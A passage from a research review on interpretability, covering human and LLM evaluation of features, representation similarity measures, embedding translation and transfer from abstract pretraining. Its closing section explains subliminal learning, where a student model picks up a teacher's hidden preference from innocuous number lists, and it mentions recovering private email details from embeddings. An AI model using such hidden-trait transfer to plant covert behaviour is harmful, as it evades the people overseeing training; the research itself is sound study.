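For every feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heat maps of where it is active in each photograph. In the pointing task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new image. A click on a spot with average activation scores 50, and one on the most active spot scores 100. For example, if the average activation is higher than the activation in 60 per cent of the image, a click on a spot more active than 80 per cent of the image is halfway from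 average to the top and scores 75. This scoring puts features that are active in one small spot on the same scale as features spread over the whole image.

In the describing task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the similarity, measured by CLIP, between a description and the active parts of the nine photographs. Mismatched descriptions score about 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

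| Model | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models on pointing, plausibility and agreement, although all five models are about the same size. The result held when the researchers kept only features that reappeared in a second sparse autoencoder with a different random start. The plausibility result also held when they replaced CLIP with other scoring models.

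The size of the lead on pointing is less certain, because the correct answers come from heat maps, which are estimates of where a feature is active. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks using heat maps made a different way, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 and SigLIP still scored lowest. So the evidence that those two are hard to interpret is stronger than the evidence that foundation models in general are.

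#### What predicted the scores

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between readability and how well a model classified images, outlined objects or grouped the parts of one object. They conclude that readability and capability are largely independent. But with six models, a correlation is significant only if it reaches around 0.8 in either direction, so a moderate trade-off between readability and performance could easily go undetected. The correlations with classification and outlining were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77.

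Readability correlated with locality, which is how much a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image. Across the six models, locality had a correlation of 0.91 with the pointing score and 0.99 with plausibility, probably because a small active region gives people something definite to look at, while a diffuse one makes them guess what large parts of several photographs have in common. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, did much better than DINOv2 on pointing.

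Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar pattern among individual units and found no reliable one, but they studied neurons and used the older test. Both results may be right, since a property can distinguish whole models without predicting which of a model's units are readable.

The other predictor of readability was how closely similarity in a model matched people's judgements at a coarse level, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or grass. The correlations with readability were about 0.85 on one set of human judgements, but between 0.6 and 0.71, and not significant, on another. Matching people on fine distinctions, such as between two species of butterfly, didn't predict readability, and neither did attending to the same parts of an image as people do. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that locality and coarse similarity may vary together, so tests on six models can't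 show which of the two matters.

#### Confidence is a poor guide

Participants were most confident about DINOv2, with an average rating of 3.68, yet it came last on pointing and agreement and second to last on the plausibility of its descriptions. The confidence ratings differ little between models, so their exact order may not mean much. But participants were clearly no less confident about a model whose features they located badly and described inconsistently.

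Researchers often present a feature as a row of top images with a label, and the reader decides whether the label fits. Colin and colleagues note that DINOv2 has served as a reference for interpretable representations. Readers may find its features easy to name but still name them wrongly.

### What happens beyond the top examples?

Most of these tests use only inputs that activate a feature strongly. Zimmermann and colleagues made their test harder for two models by taking the two new images from around the top and bottom 1 per cent of the ranking instead of the very ends. The examples that people studied stayed the same. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic examples it dropped almost to chance. Units that were easy to interpret in the first test were not reliably easy in the harder one.

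*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports a similar test for text, with milder results. Judges looked for the intruder among five short texts, four that activate a feature and one that doesn't. The four came from the same tenth of the feature's range of activation strengths. The researchers themselves judged 56 features of a small language model. They found the intruder 65 per cent of the time on average, and 78 per cent when the four texts activated the feature most strongly, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. A third of the features scored above 80 per cent, and one in seven scored below 30 per cent.

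A language model was then asked to find a weakly activating text among four strongly activating ones, and it succeeded 51 per cent of the time. This means that weak and strong examples often differ in kind, because telling them apart should have been close to impossible if a feature only marked the presence of one thing. A label based on the strongest texts may therefore describe only part of what activates the feature.

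Paulo and Belrose count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell from examples what will activate it, even if that person can't put the pattern into words. This is a reasonable standard for recognising a pattern, but someone who wants to report or search for it still needs a description.

The intruder test has also been used outside language and photographs. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied it to a model of protein structure, and 61 of 141 features scored significantly better than chance.

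### Labels that fit but predict badly

Naming a feature and predicting its activity are different skills. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) asked people to name two features of a vision model and then predict how active each would be in different parts of other images. Most participants correctly identified "branches" and "water". The average correlation between their predictions and the real activity was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, but it varied widely between people.

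In six of the 20 images for the prediction task, the feature was not active anywhere. Only seven of the 16 participants recognised all or nearly all of these, and those seven had written more detailed descriptions than the rest. With two features and 16 people, the study is too small to give a general rate, though it shows how a correct but loose name can lead people to expect a feature where it is absent. Colin and colleagues' pointing task can't detect this error, because the researchers chose images that have the feature.

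A label can also pass a test on its own but turn out to be misleading when compared with another feature's label. In a study of how people check labels, *DECODE* (2026) describes a participant who compared two features, one active on "state" and the other on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state". The first feature's label was accurate, and only the comparison revealed that the two features split the words arbitrarily, an example of the absorption described earlier.

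### Can language models replace human judges?

Dictionaries now contain too many features for people to check, so language models do most of the judging. In the intruder tests, the language models agree with people fairly well. Paulo and Belrose found a correlation of 0.85 between their scores and those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model generally rated features as less readable than the two researchers did, which suggests it wasn't relying on obscure patterns that people miss.

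Musil and Mareček noticed that GPT-3.5 tended to choose words at certain positions in the list, so they asked each question five times with the words in rotated order. GPT-4 later found the intruder on about 51 per cent of the ICA questions, compared with 42 per cent for people. The questions were not exactly the same, but the gap suggests that, as models improve, they may be able to interpret dimensions that people cannot.

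High agreement between a model and human annotators can also hide differences in how they score features. *C²R* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini with three human annotators on 30 features. The model matched 97.3 per cent of their predictions about which texts would activate a feature, but the correlation between the resulting scores was only 0.74. If most predictions are easy, a model can get nearly all of them right and still rank the features differently from people.

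Judges can accept wrong explanations or reject correct ones. *LatentLens* (2026), which presents a method for describing what vectors represent in models that handle images and text, found that GPT-5 invented connections more often when it saw whole sentences instead of single words. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examined explanations that a judge had scored zero and found that only 27.7 per cent were genuine failures of the model that wrote them. Other causes included faulty reference labels and judges that rejected a correct answer for being worded differently.

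The largest problem may be the choice of examples. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) used four common methods to score the labels of about 250 features in each of two language models. They varied the collection of texts, the random sample of examples, the model that wrote the labels and the wording of the labels. Together, these four choices affected the scores more than the design of the sparse autoencoder did.

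In one case, the choice of random sample accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in scores, while the design of the autoencoder accounted for less than 7 per cent. With three of the four methods, the ten best features from one sample overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as two random selections would. The labels stayed similar, so reading them would not have revealed the problem.

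Average scores were much more stable than the scores of individual features, so comparing large groups of features, as Heap and colleagues did with trained and random networks, is safer than listing a model's most interpretable features. But the scoring method still matters. Detection, in which the judge predicts which texts activate a feature, was the most stable of the four methods. Heap and colleagues' result relied on fuzzing, in which the judge checks marked words. Fuzzing was unreliable throughout, and its scores changed even when a label was only reworded.

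## Do different networks, and people, form the same representation?

Different networks often give an input the same near neighbours, but the exact distances between inputs agree much less closely. People and networks also group objects in partly different ways. Comparing networks helps interpretation because a pattern that recurs in many independently trained networks is less likely to be an accident of one random initialisation or design. The pattern could still come from quirks in their shared data, and people may have no name for it.

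### Two ways to measure similarity

Because two networks may have different axes and different numbers of dimensions, similarity measures compare how each network arranges the same set of inputs.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the dot products at once:

1. Run the same n inputs through both networks and keep one vector per input from each.
2. Subtract each network's average vector from all its vectors.
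3. For each network, make a table of the dot products between every pair of inputs. Call the tables K and L.
4. Treat each table as one long list of numbers and compute the cosine similarity of the two lists:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√Σ Kᵢⱼ² · √Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Here are three made-up networks that each embed four words. Their average vectors are already zero.

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
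| dog | (3, 1) | (1.1, 1) | (1, 1.1) |
| wolf | (3, −1) | (1.1, −1) | (1, −1.1) |
| car | (−3, 1) | (−1.1, 1) | (−1, 1.1) |
| bus | (−3, −1) | (−1.1, −1) | (−1, −1.1) |

The dot products of "dog" with the four words are 10, 8, −8 and −10 in network A, and 2.21, 0.21, −0.21 and −2.21 in network B. The other rows contain the same numbers in different orders, so the CKA of A and B is the cosine of these two lists, which is 0.84. CKA is 0.72 for A and C, and 0.98 for B and C.

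The other measure, mutual nearest neighbours, ignores the size of the distances. The score is the share of each input's k nearest neighbours that two networks have in common, averaged over all inputs. With k = 1, A and B score 1, because both pair "dog" with "wolf" and "car" with "bus". In network C the nearest word to "dog" is "car", so B and C score 0 although their CKA is almost perfect. The measure can therefore detect small differences that CKA barely registers, but it can also exaggerate them.

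### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even when some process images and others process text. They suggested that all such networks approach the same statistical model of the world, and named the idea the Platonic representation hypothesis after Plato's theory of ideal forms. As evidence, they embedded images with vision models and the matching texts with language models. The better the language model, the more closely each text's nearest neighbours matched those of its image in the vision models.

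*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some of this apparent similarity can arise by chance, and that the chance level depends on the measure. If two networks are unrelated, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in one network has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among its k nearest neighbours in the other, where n is the number of inputs. With ten neighbours and 1,001 inputs, the expected share of neighbours in common is 0.01, however many dimensions the networks have.

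The chance level of CKA rises with the number of dimensions, d. For random vectors whose coordinates vary independently and equally, it is roughly d/(n + d), where n is the number of inputs. Two unrelated networks with 1,024 dimensions would score about 0.5 on 1,024 inputs. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so both similarity tables have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, which makes them look alike. Real representations usually vary along fewer directions, so their chance level tends to be lower, but it still rises with d.

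Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers often don't know which layers should match, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks give 2,304, and more comparisons make a high score by chance more likely. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so their scores can rise even if their representations are no more alike.

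Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling. They randomly reorder one network's inputs, so that its vector for a dog might now line up with the other network's vector for a bus, and then repeat the whole search for the best pair of layers. Doing this many times shows what scores chance can produce. If only 5 per cent of those scores exceed a threshold τ, a real score s becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

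or zero if s is below τ. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 images with matching text. CKA's correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. After the correction, a version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no similarity, so even close neighbours were not at matching distances.

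Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that capable networks converge on which inputs are near each other. This claim is narrower than the Platonic one, though the original evidence may have supported little more. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that Huh and colleagues had themselves reported only a very weak trend with CKA.

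### Is the similarity only local?

CKA and mutual nearest neighbours differ in two ways. CKA covers the whole space and depends on the sizes of the dot products, while the neighbour measure covers small regions and depends only on which inputs are close. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that the second difference matters more, and introduces a measure that covers the whole space but ignores distances.

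The score is the share of links that two networks' minimum spanning trees have in common. Each tree is built by linking the two closest inputs, then the next closest pair, and so on, skipping any pair that existing links already connect. The finished tree joins all n inputs with n − 1 links. For unrelated networks, the score would be about 2/n, or 0.002 for 1,024 inputs.

All 204 pairs of models scored above chance, and the scores generally rose with model size. You et al. conclude that networks also converge on the global pattern of links. But the link from an input to its nearest neighbour always belongs to the tree, so at least half of the tree's links are nearest-neighbour links. This overlap may explain much of the 0.97 correlation between the new measure and the old one. A score based only on the remaining links would be a better test of global structure.

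Their results on distance are more convincing. They kept the same neighbours and links but gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two networks. On the mildest setting, a 10 per cent difference in length reduces a link's weight to 0.91, and the average scores fell to about 85 per cent of their original level. On the next setting, the same difference reduces the weight to 0.39, and the average scores fell to about 37 per cent of their original level.

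Some decline was inevitable, because the weights can only lower a score. More importantly, scores also rose less steeply with model size as the test became stricter, both for neighbours and for the tree. You et al. found the same pattern with video and text. So more capable networks become more alike in which inputs they place together, but much less so in how far apart they place inputs.

### Why would neighbours match when distances don't?

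Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation based on linear features. They assume that every input has a short list of attributes, the same for all networks. They also assume that each network stores these attributes along its own directions and with its own strengths, and adds some noise.

Suppose dogs and cats both have the attributes "animal" and "pet", while wolves have only "animal". If a network represents the two attributes as perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 1, the cosine between dog and wolf is 0.71. If another network gives "animal" a strength of 3 and keeps "pet" at 1, that cosine is 0.95. The cosine between dog and cat is 1 in both networks, so the cat is the dog's nearest neighbour in both, even though the cosine between dog and wolf differs.

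To test this, they trained sparse autoencoders on 30 representations from text, image and combined models with up to 4 billion parameters. The sparse features usually gave more similar neighbours than the original vectors, especially when comparing images with text. However, they discarded features active on more than 10 per cent of the inputs, and subtracting each model's average vector also made every pair of models more similar. Part of the gain from sparse features may therefore come from removing what most inputs have in common, whether or not the features are the right ones.

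Noise should matter more for inputs that are rare in the training data. As expected, Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text embedding models had more similar neighbours for common words than for rare ones. Similarity fell roughly in line with the rise in 1/√f, where f is a word's frequency, just as an average becomes less precise when the sample shrinks. The pattern remained when they used only single-token words or words from one part of speech.

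Huh and colleagues had suggested another cause, that different networks approximate the same table of pointwise mutual information, the measure of co-occurrence introduced earlier. Bangachev and colleagues object that images and text may have different tables, and that vectors of a few thousand numbers can reproduce a table for billions of inputs only if the table is unusually simple. The two explanations may still be compatible, because in the attribute model for word vectors, shared attributes produce the table's main patterns.

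### Does agreement show what a representation is about?

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept that networks may develop similar internal structures but deny that this shows what the structures represent. They draw on a problem the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised in 1987. Suppose an internal state occurs when a person sees a dog, and also when the person sees a horse in poor light. We would like to say that the state represents dogs and that the person has mistaken the horse for a dog. But if a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "dog or horse in poor light", and the person has made no mistake.

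The similarity score between two networks can't be used to identify which of their responses are errors. If both networks respond to dogs and to badly lit horses, they can have identical neighbours, whichever of those responses is wrong.

Landau and Keren look for an answer in what a state does for the system. In one family of theories, a state represents dogs if its function is to help the system respond successfully to dogs. Some versions tie that function to evolution, which would exclude neural networks, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea also allows functions to come from learning. To find out what a network represents, researchers would then need to study how later parts of the network use the state and how the state helps the network succeed at a task.

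They also cite Gröger and colleagues' result as a practical example of Fodor's problem. The two problems are different, because shuffling can correct for chance similarity, but Fodor's question would remain even if two networks matched perfectly. The objection applies to the claim that networks are converging on reality itself. A more modest version of the Platonic hypothesis, that networks learn similar statistics from similar data, doesn't require a theory of what representations are about.

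### Translating embeddings without a dictionary

If two networks arrange texts in similar ways, we should be able to translate embeddings from one to the other without knowing which embeddings belong to the same text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called *vec2vec*. It works a little like aligning two unlabelled maps of the same country by the pattern of their towns, which has to be irregular for the alignment to work.

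The method passes each network's embeddings through a small adapter into a shared space, and through another adapter into the other network's space. Training combines several goals:

- A second network should be unable to tell translated embeddings from real ones, as in a generative adversarial network.
- Translating an embedding to the other space and back should return the original.
- Passing an embedding through the shared space and back into its own space should also return the original.
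- Translation should preserve the dot products between texts.

Jha and colleagues trained it on two separate sets of a million passages, one for each network, so it never saw a matching pair. They translated embeddings of new texts and checked how often the nearest of 8,192 real embeddings belonged to the right text. The table shows some of the results, first for questions and Wikipedia answers like those in the training data, then for medical records.

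| Translation | Questions and answers | Medical records |
|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% |
| Stella to GTR | 100% | 56% |
| Granite to GTE | 95% | 8% |
| GTR to E5 | 84% | 1% |

The perfect score in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because the embeddings of GTE, Stella and E5 matched at least 99 per cent of the time in the first test without translation. All three models are based on BERT, and their embeddings may match because they started from the same pretrained weights. GTR and Granite have different origins, and without translation their embeddings almost never matched those of the other models. The high scores in the first column for pairs that include either model are therefore strong evidence of shared structure.

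The medical results show that a translation learned from one kind of text may not extend to another. Even a score of 8 per cent is far above the chance level of about 0.01 per cent, but it is too low for reliable translation. Training was also unstable, and the researchers kept the best of several runs.

Jha and colleagues also report the average cosine between a translated embedding and the correct one, but this can be misleading, and the accuracy figures are much more informative. For translations from GTR to E5, the average cosine was 0.83 on the first test. A simpler method that was wrong almost every time also scored 0.83, presumably because E5's embeddings all point in similar directions.

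These results are consistent with the weak agreement on distances between vision and language models, because vec2vec translates between models that all embed text. Its adapters are also non-linear, so they can stretch and bend a space as well as rotate it. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses linear transformations instead.

Translating embeddings from one model's space to another's can help people read them, even though the translation itself doesn't require anyone to interpret them. Someone who obtains a database of embeddings from an unknown model can translate them into a known model's space and use existing tools to extract information about the original texts. Jha and colleagues recovered details of private emails this way.

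### Axes that match across languages

Independent component analysis (ICA) can show whether individual axes match, not just whole spaces. Yamagiwa and colleagues found matching axes between word vectors and BERT, and among five image models, in addition to the similar axes in seven languages described earlier.

When the matched axes were used to translate English words into five other European languages, ICA put the right translation first 19 per cent of the time with one set of word vectors and 43 per cent with another. Methods that learned a mapping from known translations scored about 85 and 79 per cent, and principal component analysis scored 1 and 2 per cent. So the ICA axes have much in common across languages, but matching them one to one loses a lot of information that a full mapping keeps.

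The second set more likely did better because of the word vectors themselves than because its creators had already aligned the languages. Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest the alignment explanation, but their own control makes it unlikely. The ICA score stayed at 43 per cent when they randomly rotated and rescaled each language's vectors, which would undo such an alignment.

ICA can give different axes on different runs, so Li, Matsuda and Yanaka ran it ten times each on English, Japanese and Chinese word vectors (*Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, 2024). Of the 300 axes, 118 were highly reproducible in English, 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese. They then used a statistical test to find matches among the 118 most reproducible axes from each language, which gave 47 groups, 26 of them including all three languages. The themes included war, religion, film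 and mathematics.

Some matches were loose. The top words of one English axis were "boat", "sail" and "buoy", while those of the matching Japanese axis meant "fishing industry", "fisherman" and "whaling". Li and colleagues asked five people who knew all three languages whether the matched axes were similar enough. Agreement among the five was only fair, at 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues interpret this as fair agreement between the axes and human judgement, but the statistic only measures whether the judges gave the same answers.

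### Do shared dimensions have names?

Dimensions that many models share seem to be much easier to name than rare ones. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 vision models using 22,248 photographs of objects. For each model, they made a table of how similarly it represents each pair of photographs. They then gave each photograph 50 numbers, all zero or positive, chosen so that the dot products between photographs matched the table as closely as possible. Ruling out negative numbers rules out most rotations, so these dimensions are less arbitrary than those of an ordinary embedding.

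They matched the dimensions of each pair of models one to one and scored each dimension by how well it matched its counterparts in all the other models, again using shuffling to correct for chance. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same model typically reached 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions varied considerably between models.

People then looked at the 64 top photographs for each of 1,059 representative dimensions. They found no clear pattern in 78 per cent of the least shared dimensions, but in only 4 per cent of the most shared. Eighty per cent of the most shared dimensions grouped photographs by kind of object or by concept, sometimes combined with similar appearance. Like other labels based on top examples, these may fit weaker examples less well.

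On average, the least shared dimensions contributed about as much to a model's table of similarities as the most shared ones did. Much of what makes two photographs similar for one network is therefore specific to that network and hard to put into words. Differences in design, training task, training data, size and performance did not explain which dimensions were widely shared. But models with more of the shared dimensions better predicted human similarity judgements and activity in a visual area of macaque brains.

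### Comparing networks with people

Researchers can compare dimensions in people and networks directly by giving both the same task. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, used an odd-one-out task, in which participants choose which of three objects is least like the others. They had 4.7 million human choices covering 1,854 objects. For the network, VGG-16, they took the vectors of three images from the layer before the output, found the pair with the largest dot product and counted the third image as the odd one out. They generated 20 million choices this way.

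They then fitted an embedding to each set of choices, keeping most values at zero and the rest positive. This gave 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Two experts, who didn't know which dimensions came from people and which from the network, rated each one as visual (such as "round" or "green"), semantic (such as "food") or a mixture. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while most of the network's were visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same bias. It was smaller but still present in CLIP, which learned from images with captions.

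The network's dimensions were harder to interpret than they first seemed. Heat maps highlighted the expected parts of images, new images generated to score highly on a dimension fitted its label, and changing an image's colour, shape or background largely had the expected effect. But the researchers found mismatches when they compared each human dimension with the most similar network dimension. The best pairs had a correlation of 0.80, and the others matched less well. The network's "animal" dimension was very low for some images of animals and high for some cages and mesh. Its "string" dimension also included thin, curved objects that were not string-like.

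This is a reason for caution about the standard methods for checking a label. Each started from the network's dimension and confirmed that the label fitted. The human dimension provided an independent record of which images people would include, which those methods lacked.

The overall correlation between the human and network similarities was 0.55, which hides these differences. People and the network often made the same choice for different reasons. A person might reject a car because the other two objects are animals, while the network rejects it because the other two are brown. The task may exaggerate the contrast, though, because people comparing three objects can draw on everything they know about them. Mahner and colleagues leave open whether human vision relies on visual cues like the network's when it is only recognising an object.

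People's choices also may not determine a single set of dimensions. *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method for finding dimensions in any table of similarities, even an incomplete one. The method hides some of the entries, tries different numbers of dimensions and keeps the number that best predicts the hidden ones. On the human odd-one-out choices it selected 35 dimensions, which predicted 64.0 per cent of new choices, while an older embedding with 66 dimensions predicted 64.1 per cent. Guessing would give 33.3 per cent, and people agreed on repeated questions only 67.7 per cent of the time.

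Two descriptions of human similarity judgements can therefore be almost equally accurate even though one has nearly twice as many dimensions. A network dimension with no human counterpart in one description might have one in the other, so researchers should check conclusions about individual dimensions with more than one method. The new method gave stable dimensions when rerun from different random starts, and it found interpretable themes in data from human judgements, brain recordings and CLIP, such as the distinction between living and non-living things. But it analyses each dataset separately, so researchers still have to match the human and network dimensions afterwards. Mahner and colleagues propose analysing the datasets together, which could separate shared dimensions from those found in only one.

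## What does transfer learning reveal about what was learned?

Transfer learning shows how general a representation is, but very little about whether people could describe it. For example, AlphaEarth's encoder learned by reconstructing measurements, but the 64 numbers it produces also helped small models map oil palm plantations. The numbers must therefore hold information about land that is useful beyond the original task. However, a new task can benefit from a previously trained network for several reasons, some unrelated to shared concepts.

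### Which layers transfer?

The classic experiment comes from Yosinski, Clune and colleagues' *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). They randomly split the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into two sets of 500, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. To test the first three layers, they copied them from network A, froze them, added five new layers with random weights and trained those on B. They repeated this for every number of copied layers from one to seven. If the new network performed as well on B as one trained entirely on B, the copied features were general enough for both tasks.

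As a control, they also copied and froze layers from network B, then trained new upper layers on B's original task. One might expect no drop in performance, because the frozen layers had already been trained on that task.

| Copied layers | From B, the same task | From A, the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 or 2 | No loss | Almost no loss |
| Up to 3 | Some loss | Slight loss |
| Up to 4 or 5 | Largest loss | Clear loss, mostly from cutting the network |
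| Up to 6 or 7 | Almost no loss | Clear loss, mostly because the features suit A |

The control performs worse because of what Yosinski and colleagues call co-adaptation. Neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during training, and new upper layers couldn't relearn that arrangement with the lower ones frozen. A failed transfer from a middle layer may therefore reflect where the network was cut more than how general its features are.

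How general the features seem also depends on the choice of tasks. Both random halves of ImageNet contain several kinds of cat, so features for cats help with both. When one half contained man-made things and the other natural things, copying seven layers lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points, compared with 8 for the random halves. The copied layers still worked better than untrained ones. With three or more untrained layers, accuracy was close to chance, although other training settings might have improved it.

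Fine-tuning the copied layers removed the loss and made the networks 1.6 points more accurate on average than networks trained only on B. The control networks trained for just as long without improving, so longer training doesn't explain the gain.

### Does the new task need familiar content?

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, tested whether pretraining helps even when the new images contain nothing recognisable. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network to classify photographs, clip art and quick line drawings. They also cut these images into square blocks, as small as a single pixel, and shuffled the blocks. A picture of a dog shuffled pixel by pixel has the same colours in the same amounts, but no edges, ears or legs.

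For photographs and clip art, pretraining improved final accuracy less when the images were shuffled in smaller blocks, which suggests that the network had been reusing features for recognisable shapes. This decline did not occur for line drawings. The effect on training speed was clearer, as pretrained networks learned the shuffled images at a fairly steady pace while networks that started from random weights slowed down drastically.

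Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that pretraining passes on low-level statistics, such as how often each pixel value occurs, as well as features. Training on almost anything may also leave the weights at sizes that make further learning easy. In either case, faster learning on a new task is poor evidence that it shares concepts with the pretraining task.

They also found that pretraining strongly influences which features a network ends up with. In an early block of layers, two networks fine-tuned on chest X-rays from the same pretrained weights had a CKA of 0.82, compared with 0.009 for two networks trained on the X-rays from random weights. Similarity between networks that started from the same pretrained model may therefore come from that model, as with the embedding models based on BERT.

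### Can brackets teach a model English?

If the content doesn't have to match, pretraining might work with data that have no content. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained language models on strings of brackets before training them on English. In the most useful of their artificial languages, every bracket that opens has to close, but pairs may cross, as in ([{])}. After about 30 million tokens of this language, a model with a billion parameters matched the final performance of ordinary training with 1.10 billion tokens in total instead of 1.63 billion, or 33 per cent fewer.

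The structure of the strings mattered. Random strings made the model worse at English, and so did strings that only repeat a sequence, such as 123123. Strings that copied just the frequencies of short bracket sequences did worse than real bracket strings. Hu and colleagues think the best languages have nested dependencies, as sentences do, and rules that a transformer can learn reliably.

They also found evidence that the model reuses what it learned. After the bracket training, they identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for brackets. Once the model had learned English, they switched off the other half. The model then predicted text and recognised grammatical sentences better than when they kept a random half.

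In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on the output of simple algorithms, such as sorting a list or removing duplicates. After 2 to 10 million tokens of this data, the models matched ordinary training with 55 per cent of the usual amount of web text, 67 per cent of the code or 86 per cent of the mathematics. On small test tasks, the benefit vanished when the researchers shuffled the tokens within each training sequence. Accuracy also dropped sharply when they shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which preserves the weights' sizes but destroys their arrangement, so the sizes alone don't explain the gains, at least for these models.

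A third source of data is the cellular automaton, a grid of cells that changes step by step according to a rule about neighbouring cells. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) gave each training sequence its own random rule, so a model could predict the next grid only by working out the rule from the earlier ones. Starting training with 164 million tokens of this data lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by up to 6 per cent. It also helped more than starting with almost ten times as many tokens of ordinary web text.

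Lee and colleagues suggest that the automata teach models to infer rules from context, which predicting text also requires. They found that the attention layers accounted for most of the benefit, and that keeping the other trained layers, which process each position separately, made models worse on web text. Jiang and colleagues, however, found that these other layers were more useful than attention for natural language.

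#### Two similar tasks with different effects

The way people describe a task can be a bad guide to what transfers from it. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) trained small models to track the contents of a simulated memory. If the instructions are to add A, add B, remove one item and add C, a stack removes the newest item and ends with A and C, while a queue removes the oldest and ends with B and C.

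Models that began with the stack task, then learned English and were fine-tuned to answer questions, scored up to 3.9 points higher out of 100 on questions that need several linked facts. Models that began with the queue task did worse than models with no artificial training. All of them predicted English text about equally well. Most people would describe both tasks as keeping track of a list, and would wrongly predict from that description that the queue task would help too. Training on the stack data before English worked much better than mixing the two, and adding the stack data after English gave no benefit.

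#### How reliable are the gains?

In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) repeated the bracket experiment in six European languages. They tested each one with four bracket languages and two ways of splitting text into tokens, and ran every combination from three random starts. For their smallest models, 20 of the 48 combinations gave a gain in all three runs, 6 gave a loss in all three, and 22 had mixed results. English accounted for 7 of the 20 consistent gains.

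The original finding therefore holds up fairly well for small English models, but a single run, like the one behind the 33 per cent figure, isn't enough to establish the size of an effect. The proposed explanation has less support. With one of the two tokenizers, strictly nested brackets usually helped more than crossing ones, the reverse of what Hu and colleagues found. Languages with more crossing dependencies in their grammar also didn't gain more from crossing brackets.

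### A preference hidden in numbers

A network can even acquire a trait from data in which people would see no sign of it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who called this effect subliminal learning. They told a language model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue lists of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tuned a student model on the lists, which never mentioned cats. The student sometimes showed a preference for cats too.

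Their explanation relies on the teacher and the student starting from the same weights. A simplified network shows why this matters. Suppose its output for an input x is w·x, where w is the list of weights, and that the teacher's training on cats adds Δ to w. The student sees only a list of numbers x. Adjusting its output towards the teacher's by gradient descent changes its weights by

η(Δ·x)x

where η is a small positive constant. The dot product of this change with Δ is η(Δ·x)², which can't be negative. Learning from the teacher's numbers therefore never moves the student's weights in the opposite direction to the teacher's training on cats, and usually moves them partly in the same direction.

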